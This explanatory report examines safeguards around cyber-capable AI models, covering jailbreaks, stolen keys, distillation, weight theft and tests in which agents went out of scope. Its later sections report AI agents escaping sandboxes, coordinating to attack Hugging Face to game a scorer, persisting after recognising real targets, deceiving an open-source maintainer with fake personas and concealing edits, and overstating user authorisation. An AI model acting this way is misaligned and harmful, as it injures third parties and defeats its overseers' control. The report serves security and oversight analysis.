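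Fable 5 returned on 1 July with a new classifier that blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases, according to *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails* (Poireault, 2026). That figure covers one technique that Anthropic already knew about, so it is little evidence of resistance to others. If each attempt had an independent 1% chance of success, someone who tried 100 times would have a 63% chance of getting through at least once. But the attempts would be conspicuous, and the person would gain little from success if Anthropic is right about what the technique can do.

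### What outside testers found

Government testers have broken Anthropic's classifiers before. Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) describes how AISI and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), tested classifiers on models such as Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 and found several universal jailbreaks. One of these led Anthropic to restructure its safeguards, because it thought that fixing the single technique would leave related ones usable. The testers built another with an automated system that started from a less effective jailbreak and improved it step by step. They found some of the weaknesses only after Anthropic had deployed the models.

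These testers had advantages that most attackers lack. Anthropic gave them versions of the models without safeguards, documents explaining how the safeguards worked and direct access to the classifiers' scores, which showed them whether each change to an attack had helped. An outsider might not have found the same jailbreaks as quickly, but the results show that the classifiers had weaknesses that skilled people could find and that internal testing had missed.

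Fable 5's safeguards did better. The US government, AISI, several private organisations and Anthropic's own teams spent thousands of hours testing them in the weeks before launch, and Anthropic said none of them had found a universal jailbreak. For Fable 5.1, Anthropic reported no evidence of a critical-severity jailbreak. All these results, including the unfavourable ones from 2025, come from Anthropic, and separate reports by the institutes would be stronger evidence.

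Even if testers find no universal jailbreak in thousands of hours, a larger number of people could still find one. Suppose testers spent 3,000 hours searching and would find one every 1,000 hours on average. They would still have about a 5% chance of finding none. After a public release, 100 people who each spent 10 hours a week on the problem would put in 1,000 hours every week. They would probably be less skilled and have less information than the official testers, but they could continue for much longer. This supports Anthropic's expectation that someone will eventually succeed, and makes fast detection especially important.

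### Keeping records of confidential work

To detect a jailbreak after it has worked, a developer needs to see what people asked and what the model answered. Anthropic retains these records for 30 days for Fable. If a researcher reports a new jailbreak, Anthropic can search the records to find out whether anyone used it during that period, and can study those cases to improve the classifiers.

Companies have good reasons to object to having their conversations stored. A bank that asks Fable to review its payment software sends the source code and receives a description of every flaw the model finds. Stored conversations like this would be valuable to a thief because many of the flaws would still be unfixed. The bank may also have promised its own clients that no other company would keep their data.

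Anthropic acknowledged that the rule "carries real costs for us with customers". The blog dcod.ch reported that Microsoft restricted its use of the model because of the rule, but it is a weak source for another company's internal decision. The rule has also hindered outside testing. *Claude's Benchmark Problems* reports that some evaluators withheld their private test questions from Fable 5 so that Anthropic would not keep copies.

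A developer could keep only the sessions that its classifiers flag, as AWS does for most of OpenAI's models on its Bedrock service. In the illustrative million sessions, the developer would keep 10,094 and delete the other 989,906, which is much better for privacy. But it would also delete the five malicious sessions that the classifier missed. If the attackers had used a new jailbreak, the developer would lose the records that could reveal it.

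Anthropic instead exempts some customers for now, letting them use Fable 5.2 with *zero data retention*, which means it does not store their prompts or the answers. The exemption also covers work on an organisation's own systems under the Cyber Verification Program, so some customers have both relaxed safeguards and no record for Anthropic to search. Classifiers can still check each request as it arrives, but if someone steals a login and uses it carefully, Anthropic has no earlier conversations to examine.

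Enterprise Frontier Safeguards, the planned system for monitoring records in the customer's own storage, should close most of this gap. Help Net Security reported that by November Anthropic was testing it privately with customers including the investment firm Bridgewater and the technology companies Salesforce and Stripe.

The new system would preserve the evidence but make it harder to compare across customers. A group that used one jailbreak through accounts at ten companies might appear in each company's records as a single odd session. An investigator who could read all ten records would see the pattern. Automated monitoring could also find it if it reported enough to Anthropic from each customer, but more reporting would make the arrangement less confidential.

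### Two attacks and who noticed them

In mid-September 2025, Anthropic itself detected early signs of an espionage campaign that used Claude Code, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Chinese Hackers Automate Cyber-Attacks With AI-Powered Claude Code*. Anthropic believed the attackers were sponsored by the Chinese state. They targeted about 30 organizations, including technology companies, banks, chemical manufacturers and government agencies, and broke into a small number of them. Anthropic published its findings on 13 November.

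The attackers claimed to work for a legitimate security firm and divided the operation into small tasks that each looked innocent. Claude inspected the targets' systems, wrote exploits, collected passwords and sorted the stolen data. Anthropic estimated that Claude did 80% to 90% of the work, while people made four to six important decisions in each campaign. Checks on individual requests are poorly suited to catching an attack like this, which is a strong argument for examining longer records.

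In another case, outsiders found the evidence because the attackers accidentally left a server open to the internet. Reuters' *Russian-speaking cybercriminals hacked 7 firms using SpaceX's Cursor AI* reported in August 2026 that a ransomware gang called Aur0ra, or Aurora, had used the agent in Cursor, a programming tool, in break-ins that spring. Gambit Security, an Israeli company, found the server and reviewed 28 chat sessions. Reuters independently examined parts of them and identified six of the victims, including a Belgian maker of cleaning products and a Scottish body that inspects helicopter landing sites.

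The hackers told the agent that the attack was a simulation, and by Gambit's account it then carried out hundreds of malicious operations. The agent ran on Claude Sonnet 4.5, a model far weaker than Mythos. It often assisted with individual steps, but Reuters could not establish how much it contributed to the break-ins. Infosecurity Magazine's *Threat Actors Abuse Cursor Agent AI to Assist Ransomware Operations* noted that the agent did not always achieve its stated objectives.

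Counts of the victims differ. Reuters reported at least seven companies, while Infosecurity Magazine reported that Gambit had counted 10 victims between 8 April and 26 May. The security company CloudSEK separately investigated what appears to be the same attacker, and found that the attacker had compromised more than 20 organisations in nine countries and had used Cursor to plan attacks. CloudSEK's count covers the whole operation, so it may include organisations breached without the help of AI.

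Anthropic, Cursor and Cursor's parent company SpaceX did not answer Reuters' questions, so it is unclear whether any of them had noticed the attacks before Gambit did. An intermediary can make misuse harder to detect. Cursor knows which customer sent each request, while Anthropic may see only that it came from Cursor, and each company may assume that the other is monitoring for misuse.

The last chat session that Reuters reviewed took place on 21 May, 14 weeks before Gambit published its report. Anthropic's 30-day rule covers Mythos-class models and did not apply to Sonnet 4.5. If it had, the records of that session could have expired around 20 June, and Anthropic might have had no records left to search when the report appeared.

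## How access spreads beyond the approved organisations

An organisation with access to a cyber-capable model can lose control of that access, for example when a thief steals a password or an employee turns dishonest. If each of n organisations independently has a chance p of leaking access in a given year, then:

P(at least one leak) = 1 − (1 − p)^n

The chance that one organisation avoids a leak during the year is 1 − p, and the chance that all n organisations avoid one is (1 − p)ⁿ.

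| Organisations | p = 0.1% | p = 1% |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 5% | 39% |
| 200 | 18% | 87% |
| 1,000 | 63% | Over 99.9% |

Both values of p are assumptions, and the real figure would differ between a large bank and a small software company. By the same formula, to keep its risk at 39% while growing from 50 organisations to 1,000, a programme would have to improve security enough to cut p from 1% to about 0.05%.

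The formula also assumes that leaks are independent, which is wrong if the organisations share a contractor or login provider. Suppose all 200 organisations used one login provider, and access could leak only through a break-in there, which had a 1% chance of happening each year. The chance of any leak in a year would be 1% instead of 87%, but one break-in would expose all 200 organisations. The average number of organisations exposed would be two a year in either case.

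Organisations face both their own risks of a leak and risks they share. If each of 200 organisations independently has a 0.1% chance of a leak, the chance of at least one leak is 18%. Adding a separate 5% chance of a break-in at a shared contractor raises it to 22%.

The formula counts every leak equally, but a leaked access key that works for an afternoon does far less harm than a copy of the model that works for years.

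### Stolen accounts and keys

A thief who takes over an account or copies an API key has whatever relaxed safeguards come with it until the login or key expires or someone cancels it.

Attackers can use stolen AI keys for weeks. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), which covers activity the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026, reports that suspected affiliates of the criminal group ShinyHunters stole AI keys while breaking into companies. They used one key for about three weeks to attack other organisations, including a French retail chain. The report also describes a French-speaking hacktivist who targeted European political parties, media and think tanks, and ran a campaign for a month entirely on stolen keys.

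A criminal can resell a stolen key or use it to run attacks at the owner's expense. The activity appears under the owner's name, which also helps hide the criminal's identity.

All the cyber operations Anthropic described used its Haiku, Sonnet and Opus models, and it found no malicious cyber activity on Fable or Mythos. That finding covers only what Anthropic detected, during a period when few organisations could prompt Mythos. Criminals were already seeking access. One Russian-speaking actor attacked about 30 AI companies in roughly four days and tried more than a dozen routes to a Claude model that Anthropic had not yet released. Anthropic says all of these attempts to reach the model failed.

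Anthropic's rule that keys expire after seven days would have shortened both long-running thefts. A key copied at a random point in its seven-day life works for another three and a half days on average. But a thief who is still inside the company's systems can copy the next key too. Anthropic described malware that kept collecting new login sessions from an infected device after the victim had reset the old ones. Expiry works better against keys that customers accidentally leave in public code or apps. Anthropic identified these exposed keys as the most common source of stolen access for fraudulent resellers.

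### Employees who misuse their own access

An approved employee can misuse the model without stealing anything. He logs in with his own security key, on a company laptop and from the company's network, so rules about logins and networks don't stop him. He can continue until his employer or the developer notices, or until he leaves and the employer closes his account.

The limits on user numbers reduce the risk of misuse across a whole programme. If 200 organisations each had 25 approved users, and one user in 10,000 misused the model each year (an invented rate), the chance of at least one case in a year would be 39%. With 75 users each, it would be 78%. The limits also leave fewer accounts for outsiders to steal.

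The employer is better placed than the model's developer to catch a dishonest tester. The employer knows which systems its team currently has permission to attack, so it can compare the model's targets with that list. The developer might see only a professional asking for a working exploit, which is a use it approved.

Closing the employee's account stops him from prompting the model, but it does not recover what he has already taken. An exploit or a list of unfixed flaws stays useful until the owners of the affected systems fix the flaws.

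### A contractor's route to Mythos Preview

The developer's contractors may also have access, although they are not among the approved organisations. On 21 April 2026 Bloomberg reported that a small group of unauthorised people had been using Mythos Preview since the day Anthropic announced its limited release.

Anthropic confirmed much less than this. It said it was investigating a report of unauthorised access through "one of our third-party vendor environments" (SiliconANGLE, 2026). It also said it had no evidence that the activity had affected its core systems or spread beyond that vendor's environment, according to The Next Web. *Anthropic Claude Mythos* (2026), a bulletin from Cal-CSIC, California's state cyber security centre, says Anthropic reported revoking the access and had no other concerns about access control.

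The other details come from Bloomberg, which relied on an unnamed source, documents, screenshots and a live demonstration. The group's members met in a private Discord channel devoted to unreleased AI models. Fortune (2026) reported that one of them worked for an Anthropic contractor and that the group also used information from an earlier breach at Mercor, an AI training start-up. On 23 April Fortune still repeated Bloomberg's statement that the group had access, so it is unclear exactly when Anthropic cut the group off.

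Bloomberg's source said the group used the model regularly but not for cyber security. Tom's Hardware's *How a cavalcade of blunders gave unauthorized users access to Claude Mythos* described simple tasks such as creating websites. The live demonstration is good evidence that the group had access, but weaker evidence that the use was harmless, because it cannot show everything the group did with the model over two weeks.

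If the account is right, none of the approved organisations had to make a mistake for outsiders to reach the model. A realistic estimate of leak risk therefore has to include the developer's suppliers as well as its customers. Monitoring for attacks would probably have missed the group, since building a website is an innocent use. Checking whether each user was authorised could have found them. Giving contractors separate systems, with access only to the models they need for their work, would also have helped.

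### Resold access

Some services illegally resell access to AI models, often to people the developer would not accept as customers. These services use large networks of fraudulent accounts. Anthropic described one network that managed more than 20,000 such accounts at once (The Hacker News, *Anthropic Says Chinese AI Firms Used 16 Million Claude Queries*, 2026). When Anthropic banned an account, a new one replaced it. Buyers can therefore keep using the model for as long as the reseller stays in business.

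Resellers mostly offer publicly available models, so their customers face the same safeguards as the public. Opening 20,000 ordinary accounts gives no access to Mythos, and the identity checks make an approved account much harder to replace than an ordinary one.

A reseller could instead buy a key stolen from an approved organisation and share it among hundreds of customers. But those customers would probably use the model quite differently from a 20-person red team, which would make the theft easier to notice.

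Resale also leads to more theft. Anthropic described a group that advertised cheap access to Claude but secretly passed its customers' requests to a different model. The group also used its software to steal the customers' Anthropic login details, which it sold to other resellers. An approved tester who tried such a service on a work laptop could lose control of her employer's access to Mythos.

### Copying a model through its answers

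Distillation gives outsiders an imitation of the original model, trained on its answers. The developer can close the accounts that collected the answers, but it cannot cancel the imitation once someone has trained it. Anthropic has attributed several large campaigns to AI companies based in China:

| Company | Disclosed by Anthropic in 2026 | Exchanges with Claude |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | February | Over 150,000 |
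| Moonshot AI | February | Over 3.4 million |
| MiniMax | February | Over 13 million |
| Alibaba | September, for May to July | Over 151 million |

The three campaigns disclosed in February used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts in total, according to Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026). Alibaba's campaign was more than nine times as large as those three combined. When Anthropic banned nearly 5,000 of the accounts Alibaba was using, Alibaba quickly moved its traffic to a second set. Anthropic made these attributions itself, and it competes with the companies it accuses.

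In September Anthropic said it had seen no attempts to distil Mythos Preview or Mythos 5. But distilling Fable could also copy some of Mythos's capabilities, because the two share weights. Fable's classifiers block most of its answers about attacks, but Anthropic's research found that distillation can help a model gain dangerous cyber capabilities even when the collected exchanges contain little about cybersecurity. General skill at reasoning and programming also helps with finding and exploiting flaws.

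The most valuable material may be a model's *reasoning traces*, the intermediate steps it writes while working towards an answer. Developers normally show customers only a summary of them. OpenAI's *Combatting adversarial distillation* describes an experiment that compared two copies of one student model, one trained on a stronger model's exact reasoning on programming and defensive security tasks and the other on what an ordinary customer would see.

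After the first round of training, the student model with the exact reasoning usually did better on cyber tests. OKDIARIO's *OpenAI dice que intentan copiar el razonamiento interno de sus modelos* (2026) reported that after further training, it did better only when both students had the most computing power OpenAI tested, and did worse when they had less. Hiding the reasoning therefore seems worthwhile, but this experiment doesn't show that it would prevent a useful copy.

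### What the new defences achieve

Anthropic concentrated on protecting this reasoning. Anthropic's *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (12 October 2026) gave early evidence that new methods had cut the data distillers collected by around 90% to 99%. The Straits Times' *New safeguards sharply reduce AI distillation attacks* said that Anthropic had banned tens of thousands of accounts, made it harder to probe Claude repeatedly through proxy networks, and reported a false-positive rate below 0.1%.

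When Anthropic released Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 on 9 November, it said that Fable 5.2 had its strongest protections against distillation so far. It also extended its block on editing earlier parts of a conversation from new API accounts to all API accounts. Help Net Security noted that the 90% to 99% figure came from Anthropic's earlier report on the techniques. The figure is not a new measurement of how well Fable 5.2 resists distillation in public use.

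A distiller who used to collect enough data in 10 days would need 100 days after even a 90% cut, and nearly three years after a 99% cut. Anthropic released three versions of Fable between June and November, so data collected that slowly would come partly from outdated models.

OpenAI reported a similar improvement on 20 November. It tested whether automated attackers could recover reasoning from an earlier request. They succeeded in 54.0% of attempts against GPT-6 Astra with its original safeguards and 0.2% against GPT-6.2 Astra. For reasoning in the current request, the success rate fell from 22.9% to 0.9%, according to Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Strengthens AI Model Safeguards Against Unauthorised Attacks*. These were internal tests, and both the model and the safeguards differ in the first comparison.

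Even when the average success rate is low, one technique may work every time. Anthropic described a lab that tested more than 12,000 requests, each with a different technique. Most failed, but the lab used the few that worked in a larger campaign. If one technique in 500 always succeeded and the rest always failed, the average success rate would be 0.2%. Someone who found that technique could still use it until the developer blocked it.

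Detection therefore still matters, and it has to cover many accounts at once. OpenAI found a campaign that began slowly on 1 July and grew to 16,000 suspicious requests from more than 4,000 users on 24 and 25 July. That averages about four requests per user, which might look unremarkable in any one account. The Tribune's *OpenAI says it disrupted large-scale effort to copy its AI model capabilities* reported that OpenAI linked the activity to a cluster of more than 15,000 users and fully disrupted it by 28 July. OpenAI attributed a core group of those users to people associated with Moonshot AI, but could not tell whether one actor was behind all the activity.

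Distillers can also buy conversations that other people have had with a model on legitimate accounts. Tom's Hardware's *US frontier AI companies warn authorities over sophisticated distillation attacks* (2026) gives this as one reason developers will find it hard to stop distillation entirely. An approved organisation's conversations with Mythos would be especially valuable because they contain the cyber answers that Fable withholds. The organisation should protect its stored conversations as carefully as its keys.

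RAND's *Countering Model Distillation* (2026) argues that technical measures alone are unlikely to remove the incentive to distil, even if they make distillation more expensive or the copies worse, and that governments may need broader policies. It seems plausible that the incentive would remain for a company that would otherwise spend far more developing the same abilities itself. This is less clear for a criminal group, which would need the skill and computing power to train a model and might find it easier to steal an access key.

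### Stolen weights

A program that uses an API key sends the key to the developer's server with each request, and the server runs the model only if the key is valid. When the developer cancels a stolen key, the thief can no longer use the model because they have no copy of it.

A thief who copies a model's weights, the file that the server runs, can run the model on other machines outside the developer's control. Cancelling keys, closing accounts or switching off the developer's own service would not affect that copy. The thief would also escape the safeguards, as the user of an open-weight model can. Running a large model requires expensive hardware, but a state or a well-funded criminal group could rent or buy it.

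Stolen weights lose some of their value as defenders fix the flaws the model can find and developers release better models. But the thief can keep using the copy against organisations that patch slowly, and can give it to others. Each recipient can pass it on, so arresting the thief might not stop it from spreading.

Developers therefore have to prevent this theft or stop it before the thief finishes copying the file. In July 2025, TechRadar's *OpenAI is reportedly upping security following rumored foreign threats* described reports that OpenAI kept proprietary technology on offline systems, restricted which employees could work on sensitive projects and blocked unapproved external network connections. OpenAI did not respond to TechRadar's questions.

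A limit on outgoing traffic also gives security staff more time to notice a theft. With a limit of 10 megabytes a second, copying one terabyte of model weights would take about 28 hours. The delay helps only if someone is watching the network while the copying happens.

The risk of weight theft depends more on how many data centres store the weights and how many employees can access them than on how many customers use a hosted service, because those customers are not given the weights. A developer that adds another cloud provider may therefore increase the risk even if the number of approved organisations stays the same.

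### Which rules close which routes

The security rules in the trusted-access programmes mostly address stolen logins and keys, and each rule leaves some way for access to leak:

| Rule | What it helps prevent | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Phishing-resistant login | Use of passwords and login codes stolen through fake websites | Sessions copied from an infected device; dishonest employees |
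| Weekly key expiry at Anthropic | Long use of a copied key | Use before it expires; theft of the next key |
| Approved networks for programs that use GPT-6 Cyber | Use or resale of a stolen key elsewhere | Misuse from inside the customer's network |
| Limits on outgoing connections in Anthropic's upper tiers | Connections from the customer's systems to places outside the test | Use of a stolen key on other machines |
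| Limits of 75 or 25 users | Misuse by large numbers of employees | Misuse by the people who remain |

Anthropic recommends its short-lived credentials in place of ordinary keys. They give a thief less time to use a stolen credential, but they do not stop an infected computer from continuing to request new ones.

These customer rules might not have stopped the people who reached Mythos Preview, because they reportedly came in through one of Anthropic's own contractors. The rules also do little to stop people from distilling public models such as Fable from their answers or stealing model weights from a data centre. With p at 1%, cutting a programme from 200 organisations to 50 would lower the chance of a customer leak from 87% to 39%, but distillation and theft would still be possible.

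## When the model acts outside its authorised scope

Even if a bank's red team passes every identity check, guards its keys and gives the model a permitted task, the model may still attack a computer that belongs to someone else. Testers often run a model as an *agent*, meaning it executes commands, reads the results and picks its next step, sometimes for hours, without a person approving each step. If the agent can't break into the server it has permission to attack, it may try to reach its goal through another company's systems.

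During tests of their hacking skill in 2026, models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google all broke into outside organisations that nobody had asked them to attack.

### OpenAI's agents and Hugging Face

In July OpenAI ran several models on ExploitGym, where each agent has to exploit a particular flaw and retrieve hidden text called a flag. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) explains that the models had fewer safeguards than the public versions. Each agent worked in a *sandbox*, an isolated virtual computer without internet access, and OpenAI intended the agents to work separately.

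But the sandboxes shared an internal server that supplied software packages. Agents found a way to leave messages for each other on it, and flaws in the server gave them a route to the internet. Two staff members of METR and a researcher from the AI safety group Redwood Research investigated at OpenAI's offices. Their report, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), counted roughly 1,200 agents on this message board, where they exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face. OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents in these experiments, so the attackers were at most a few per cent of the total.

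Many of the agents on the board had tasks that could not be solved. Of the 898 ExploitGym tasks, 198 had never been answered correctly by any OpenAI model, and these made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the board during the incident. Within hours, agents worked out how to generate the flags without exploiting anything, but they had read the published ExploitGym paper and expected the automatic scorer to reject a flag obtained by cheating. Wijk and colleagues concluded that the agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scorer worked. OpenAI's version of the scorer did not check for this kind of cheating, so the attack did not improve the agents' scores.

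One agent wrote in its reasoning that the attack was "arguably unauthorized" and then returned to the goal of finding a solution, so ignorance of the rules does not explain all of this. Agents also influenced each other. When one hesitated to run unauthorised code on Hugging Face's systems, another posted a go-ahead with a six-minute deadline.

Most of the activity came from an internal research model that OpenAI did not plan to release. In a short summary of the investigation, Greenblatt (2026) put GPT-5.6 Sol's share at roughly 5%, so the incident is weaker evidence about the models customers can use. The investigators had six days on site. OpenAI chose which dates they could examine and was allowed to redact non-public information. The investigators used AI tools, which they described as often unreliable, to read most of the transcripts. Their counts are therefore approximate but don't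 depend on OpenAI's own analysis.

OpenAI had earlier chances to stop the agents. An agent first reached the internet without permission on 26 May, and an internal team noticed such activity that month. The people who handled a shared-server outage in early July did not know how far the activity had gone. They rebuilt the server and restarted the tests, and within days the agents had a new message board. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) also reported that OpenAI missed several signs and failed to act on others. OpenAI's security alert came on 19 July, three days after Hugging Face publicly disclosed the attack.

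### Four developers and one tester

OpenAI's disclosure prompted Anthropic to search 141,006 of its own test runs for similar behaviour. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that in six of those runs, Claude models broke into the systems of three real organisations. All six runs took place in test environments run by Irregular, the security company behind FrontierCyber.

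Anthropic had told the models that they were in a simulation with no internet access, but a misunderstanding between the two companies had left the connection open. The models ran without Anthropic's usual classifiers and misuse monitoring but kept their safety training. They used basic techniques, such as exploiting weak passwords, and Anthropic says the safeguards on its public models would have blocked these actions.

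The models reacted differently to signs that their targets were real. In four runs, Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a company that happened to share its name with the fictional target, and it reached several hundred rows of live data. In all four, it recognised in its reasoning that the system was real but continued. Mythos 5 published a malicious software package that ran on 15 real systems in about an hour. It had noted in its reasoning that this would be wrong on the real internet, but then took the year on the computers' clocks, 2026, as proof that it was in a simulation. An unreleased research model scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company, then stopped when it worked out that the company was unrelated to the exercise.

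Anthropic was somewhat encouraged that the newest model was the one that stopped, but warned that this was not a controlled comparison. Each model faced a different scenario, which could easily explain the difference. Anthropic later disclosed a fourth case of unauthorised access, according to Security Arsenal's *Anthropic's Fourth Unauthorized AI System Access Incident* (2026).

Other developers had used the same tester, Irregular. OpenAI (2026) disclosed on 4 August that one of its models had exploited a real website during an Irregular test because the site's address matched the name of a fictional target. Semafor's *Hacks put pressure on third-party model testers* (2026) reported that a Meta model had also compromised an outside organisation in the firm's tests. Google later confirmed that Gemini had hacked three companies during an Irregular test in May, according to a news report quoted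 by Willison (2026).

Irregular said it had unintentionally left internet access available and blamed "human oversight" for the matching name, according to CyberScoop's *Irregular says ‘human oversight’ responsible for AI sandbox escape incidents*. The Record noted that Irregular's post examined only one of the three Anthropic incidents, the one involving the matching name. Calcalist reported Irregular's view that all the developers' cases had the same underlying cause. The matching name can't be that cause, because it does not explain the malicious package or the scan of 9,000 targets. The open connection is a better candidate, since none of these models could have reached a real company without it.

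Developers hire outside testers partly to get a view independent of their own staff. But if four developers hire the same tester, a single mistake can affect all their models. The four companies' disclosures are therefore closer to one warning about test environments than to four. They are more informative about the models, because the companies trained their models separately and the models all attacked real organisations when they could reach them.

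Using more testers would limit the damage from any one mistake, but it would also give more firms access to unreleased models with reduced safeguards, which raises the risk of a leak. Developers could avoid that trade-off by each checking for themselves that a sandbox is sealed before a test starts, though this would take more of their time.

### AISI's tests

AISI had its own incident in the same month. It was comparing two cyber ranges by running seven models on them, 122 times in all. AISI had given the agents internet access so that they could download tools, and had switched off the developers' cyber classifiers to measure what the models could do. According to OpenAI, the prompt listed the networks the agents could attack and named several systems as out of scope, but did not specify how the agents could use the internet.

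AISI's *Incident Report* describes 19 unsanctioned actions in 10 of the 122 runs. Mythos 5 took 17 of them, in 9 of its 43 runs (21%), and GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two in one of its 35 runs (3%). The runs were not independent, because most of the activity traced back to one Mythos 5 agent, which left accounts and instructions on the code-sharing site GitHub that later agents found and used. Sol also reused an access token that another developer's agent had left in public.

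In the most serious case, Mythos 5 tried to add malicious code to a public open-source project and created several fake people to press the maintainer to accept it. When someone publicly challenged the code, the model edited its earlier activity to make it look harmless. The maintainer rejected the change. AISI found no evidence of real-world harm, but it said that in several cases harm was only narrowly avoided and that avoiding it depended on people being vigilant.

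In some runs, a faulty prompt made the task look impossible to complete within the permitted scope. AISI does not think this fully explains the behaviour, because it also occurred in runs with the correct instructions. The unsanctioned activity began on 25 July, and AISI's general security monitoring detected it on 28 July. Staff then contained it in about an hour.

AISI later tested a pre-release version of GPT-6 Astra in a full simulation, again with OpenAI's cyber classifiers off. The Next Web reported in September that Astra completed an attack on out-of-scope targets in 29.2% of runs, compared with 6.3% for GPT-5.6 Sol. These attacks tampered with software that the target relied on, and nobody had asked for them. Gooding's *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing* also pointed to gaps in monitoring. Astra may not have been over four times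 as likely to start an out-of-scope attack, because a more skilled model will finish more of the attacks it starts. The rate of completed attacks still matters more to a target's owner than the reason for it.

| Test | Internet access | Safeguards | Out-of-scope targets |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's ExploitGym runs, July | Blocked, until agents exploited a shared server | Reduced | Hugging Face and OpenAI's own systems |
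| Anthropic's runs at Irregular, from April | Open by mistake | No classifiers or misuse monitoring; safety training kept | Three real organisations |
| AISI's July runs | Open on purpose | Cyber classifiers off | A real open-source project, its maintainer and other people |
| AISI's test of GPT-6 Astra | Simulated | Cyber classifiers off | Simulated |

The developers and AISI stress that the public does not get models in these configurations. That is less reassuring for approved organisations, because their testers also work with relaxed safeguards, often near real systems. Anthropic said in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) that it was preparing scope and containment guidance for organisations with Mythos 5, having first written it for outside testers.

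### What the developers measured afterwards

OpenAI's ExploitGym Honeypot test checks whether a model attacks a *honeypot*, a decoy that looks worth attacking, in this case a vulnerable service outside the permitted scope. Help Net Security's *OpenAI’s GPT-6 Cyber found 81 Firefox flaws earlier AI testing missed* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Cyber left the decoy alone in 99.93% of runs without safety instructions and in 100% with them. Business Today's *An AI model that can hack?* gives 94.49% for GPT-5.6 Cyber without the instructions. Without them, out-of-scope attacks therefore fell from 5.51% of runs with GPT-5.6 Cyber to 0.07% with GPT-6 Cyber, a nearly 80-fold drop.

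The perfect score with instructions may not be evidence of further improvement. A rate of 0.07% means OpenAI graded at least about 1,300 runs. If it graded 1,300 with instructions and the true rate was still 0.07%, it would see no attacks about 40% of the time.

OpenAI may also have tested GPT-6 Cyber on a scenario similar to one in its training. The Vanguard USA reported that the model's training included a simulated evaluation mimicking the Hugging Face incident. The Insider's *OpenAI выпустила ИИ-модель для кибербезопасности GPT-6 Cyber* reports that the honeypot test was modelled on the same incident. Training on a known failure is sensible, but success on a similar test is weaker evidence of how the model would act in an unfamiliar situation.

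Anthropic instead weakened a sandbox and counted how often a model used material from outside it. Mythos 5 did so in 39% of scenarios and Mythos 5.2 in 3.1%. The two companies' figures can't be compared, because attacking a decoy service is more serious than using a file that a faulty sandbox has exposed.

Anthropic also found that the 5.2 models voiced suspicion of being tested more often than other recent Claude models. If a model behaves better when it suspects a test, its score will overstate how well it behaves in real use. This could explain the whole drop to 3.1% only if Mythos 5.2 suspected a test in about 92% of scenarios, assuming it never left the sandbox when suspicious and otherwise behaved exactly like Mythos 5. If suspicion was less common, some of the improvement is real, although a model may also respond to a suspicion that it never writes down. The Insider reported that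 OpenAI has the same worry and tries to make its tests resemble real conditions.

Suspecting a test can also make a model more dangerous. Mythos 5 published its malicious package after concluding that the real internet was part of a simulation. A model that often suspects it is being tested might avoid an obvious decoy but still attack a real company's server because it believes the server is part of the test.

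### What a small rate means at scale

If GPT-6 Cyber's 0.07% rate carried over to ordinary use, a million runs would produce 700 out-of-scope attacks. At GPT-5.6 Cyber's rate, there would be 55,100. A group of 5,000 testers each starting one run a day would reach a million runs in 200 working days. At the 0.07% rate, a company that did 1,000 runs would have about a 50% chance of at least one such attack.

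The test rate probably won't carry over exactly. In the honeypot test a vulnerable out-of-scope target was always within reach, while many real runs take place on networks where there isn't one. Controls can also stop an attack after the model has begun it. Roughly:

attacks that succeed = runs × share with an out-of-scope target in reach × share of those in which the model attacks it × share of attacks that nothing stops

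If 10% of the million runs had such a target in reach and controls stopped 90% of the attacks, 7 would succeed instead of 700.

The rate could also be higher in real use than in the test. Real tasks can be longer, and some are impossible, as when the target is offline or already patched. Most of the trouble in July began with ExploitGym's impossible tasks. A real instruction such as "check whether our suppliers could expose us" also leaves more room for interpretation than a test with a marked boundary.

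Attacks may also come in clusters, which the formula doesn't show because it gives an average. In July, one message board drew hundreds of agents into the same attack. A company whose agents share a file store or a package server could have no incidents for a year and then have dozens of agents go out of scope in one night.

Anthropic monitored its staff's use of Mythos 5.1 for real work and found the model working around classifiers or faulty permission checks, sometimes by overstating what the user had authorised. These cases made up fewer than 0.01% of monitored completions (single responses from the model), but a long run can contain many completions. If a run had 100, each with an independent 0.01% risk, about 1% of runs would include such a case. Most of these workarounds would be far less serious than breaking into another company, and Anthropic found that their purpose was to finish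 the user's task.

### Who is responsible

In the Hugging Face case, OpenAI trained the models, built the sandboxes and ran the test, so it alone was responsible. Responsibility is harder to assign in the Irregular cases. Irregular ran the environment with the open internet connection, while Anthropic wrote the prompt containing the false statement about internet access and had not checked the connection itself. Anthropic said it would approach the fixes as if it alone were responsible.

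Anthropic at first described its incidents as closer to an operational failure than a model failure. A month later, it gave more weight to the models' behaviour and named two problems. One was motivated reasoning, in which a model explains away evidence that its targets are real. The other was a willingness to do harm to complete a narrow task.

Only the developer can correct these tendencies, and Anthropic has some evidence that training can cause them. It deliberately trained a model on 80 tasks that had allowed cheating. In simulations, this model tended to break out of its sandbox and attack other systems. The same model before that training, and several of Anthropic's public models, misbehaved less.

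When an approved organisation runs its own tests, it takes over most of Irregular's role. It chooses the target, writes the prompt and decides what the agent can connect to, although the developer requires limits on those connections at some access tiers. Anthropic's practices for outside testers would also suit these customers. A tester should confirm that the task can be solved, monitor the run live and stop it if the agent leaves its scope. The prompt should give boundaries as instructions, such as "You should not access the internet", because a claim that there is no internet may be false.

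Blocking the internet entirely is the safest default, and Anthropic now recommends it for cyber evaluations. Irregular argues that some tests need a controlled connection, because real attackers use the internet and a test without it could understate what they can do. A bank that tests its own website over the internet also needs a connection. It can allow connections only to its website's addresses, but that doesn't protect a supplier who owns one of those addresses and never agreed to the test.

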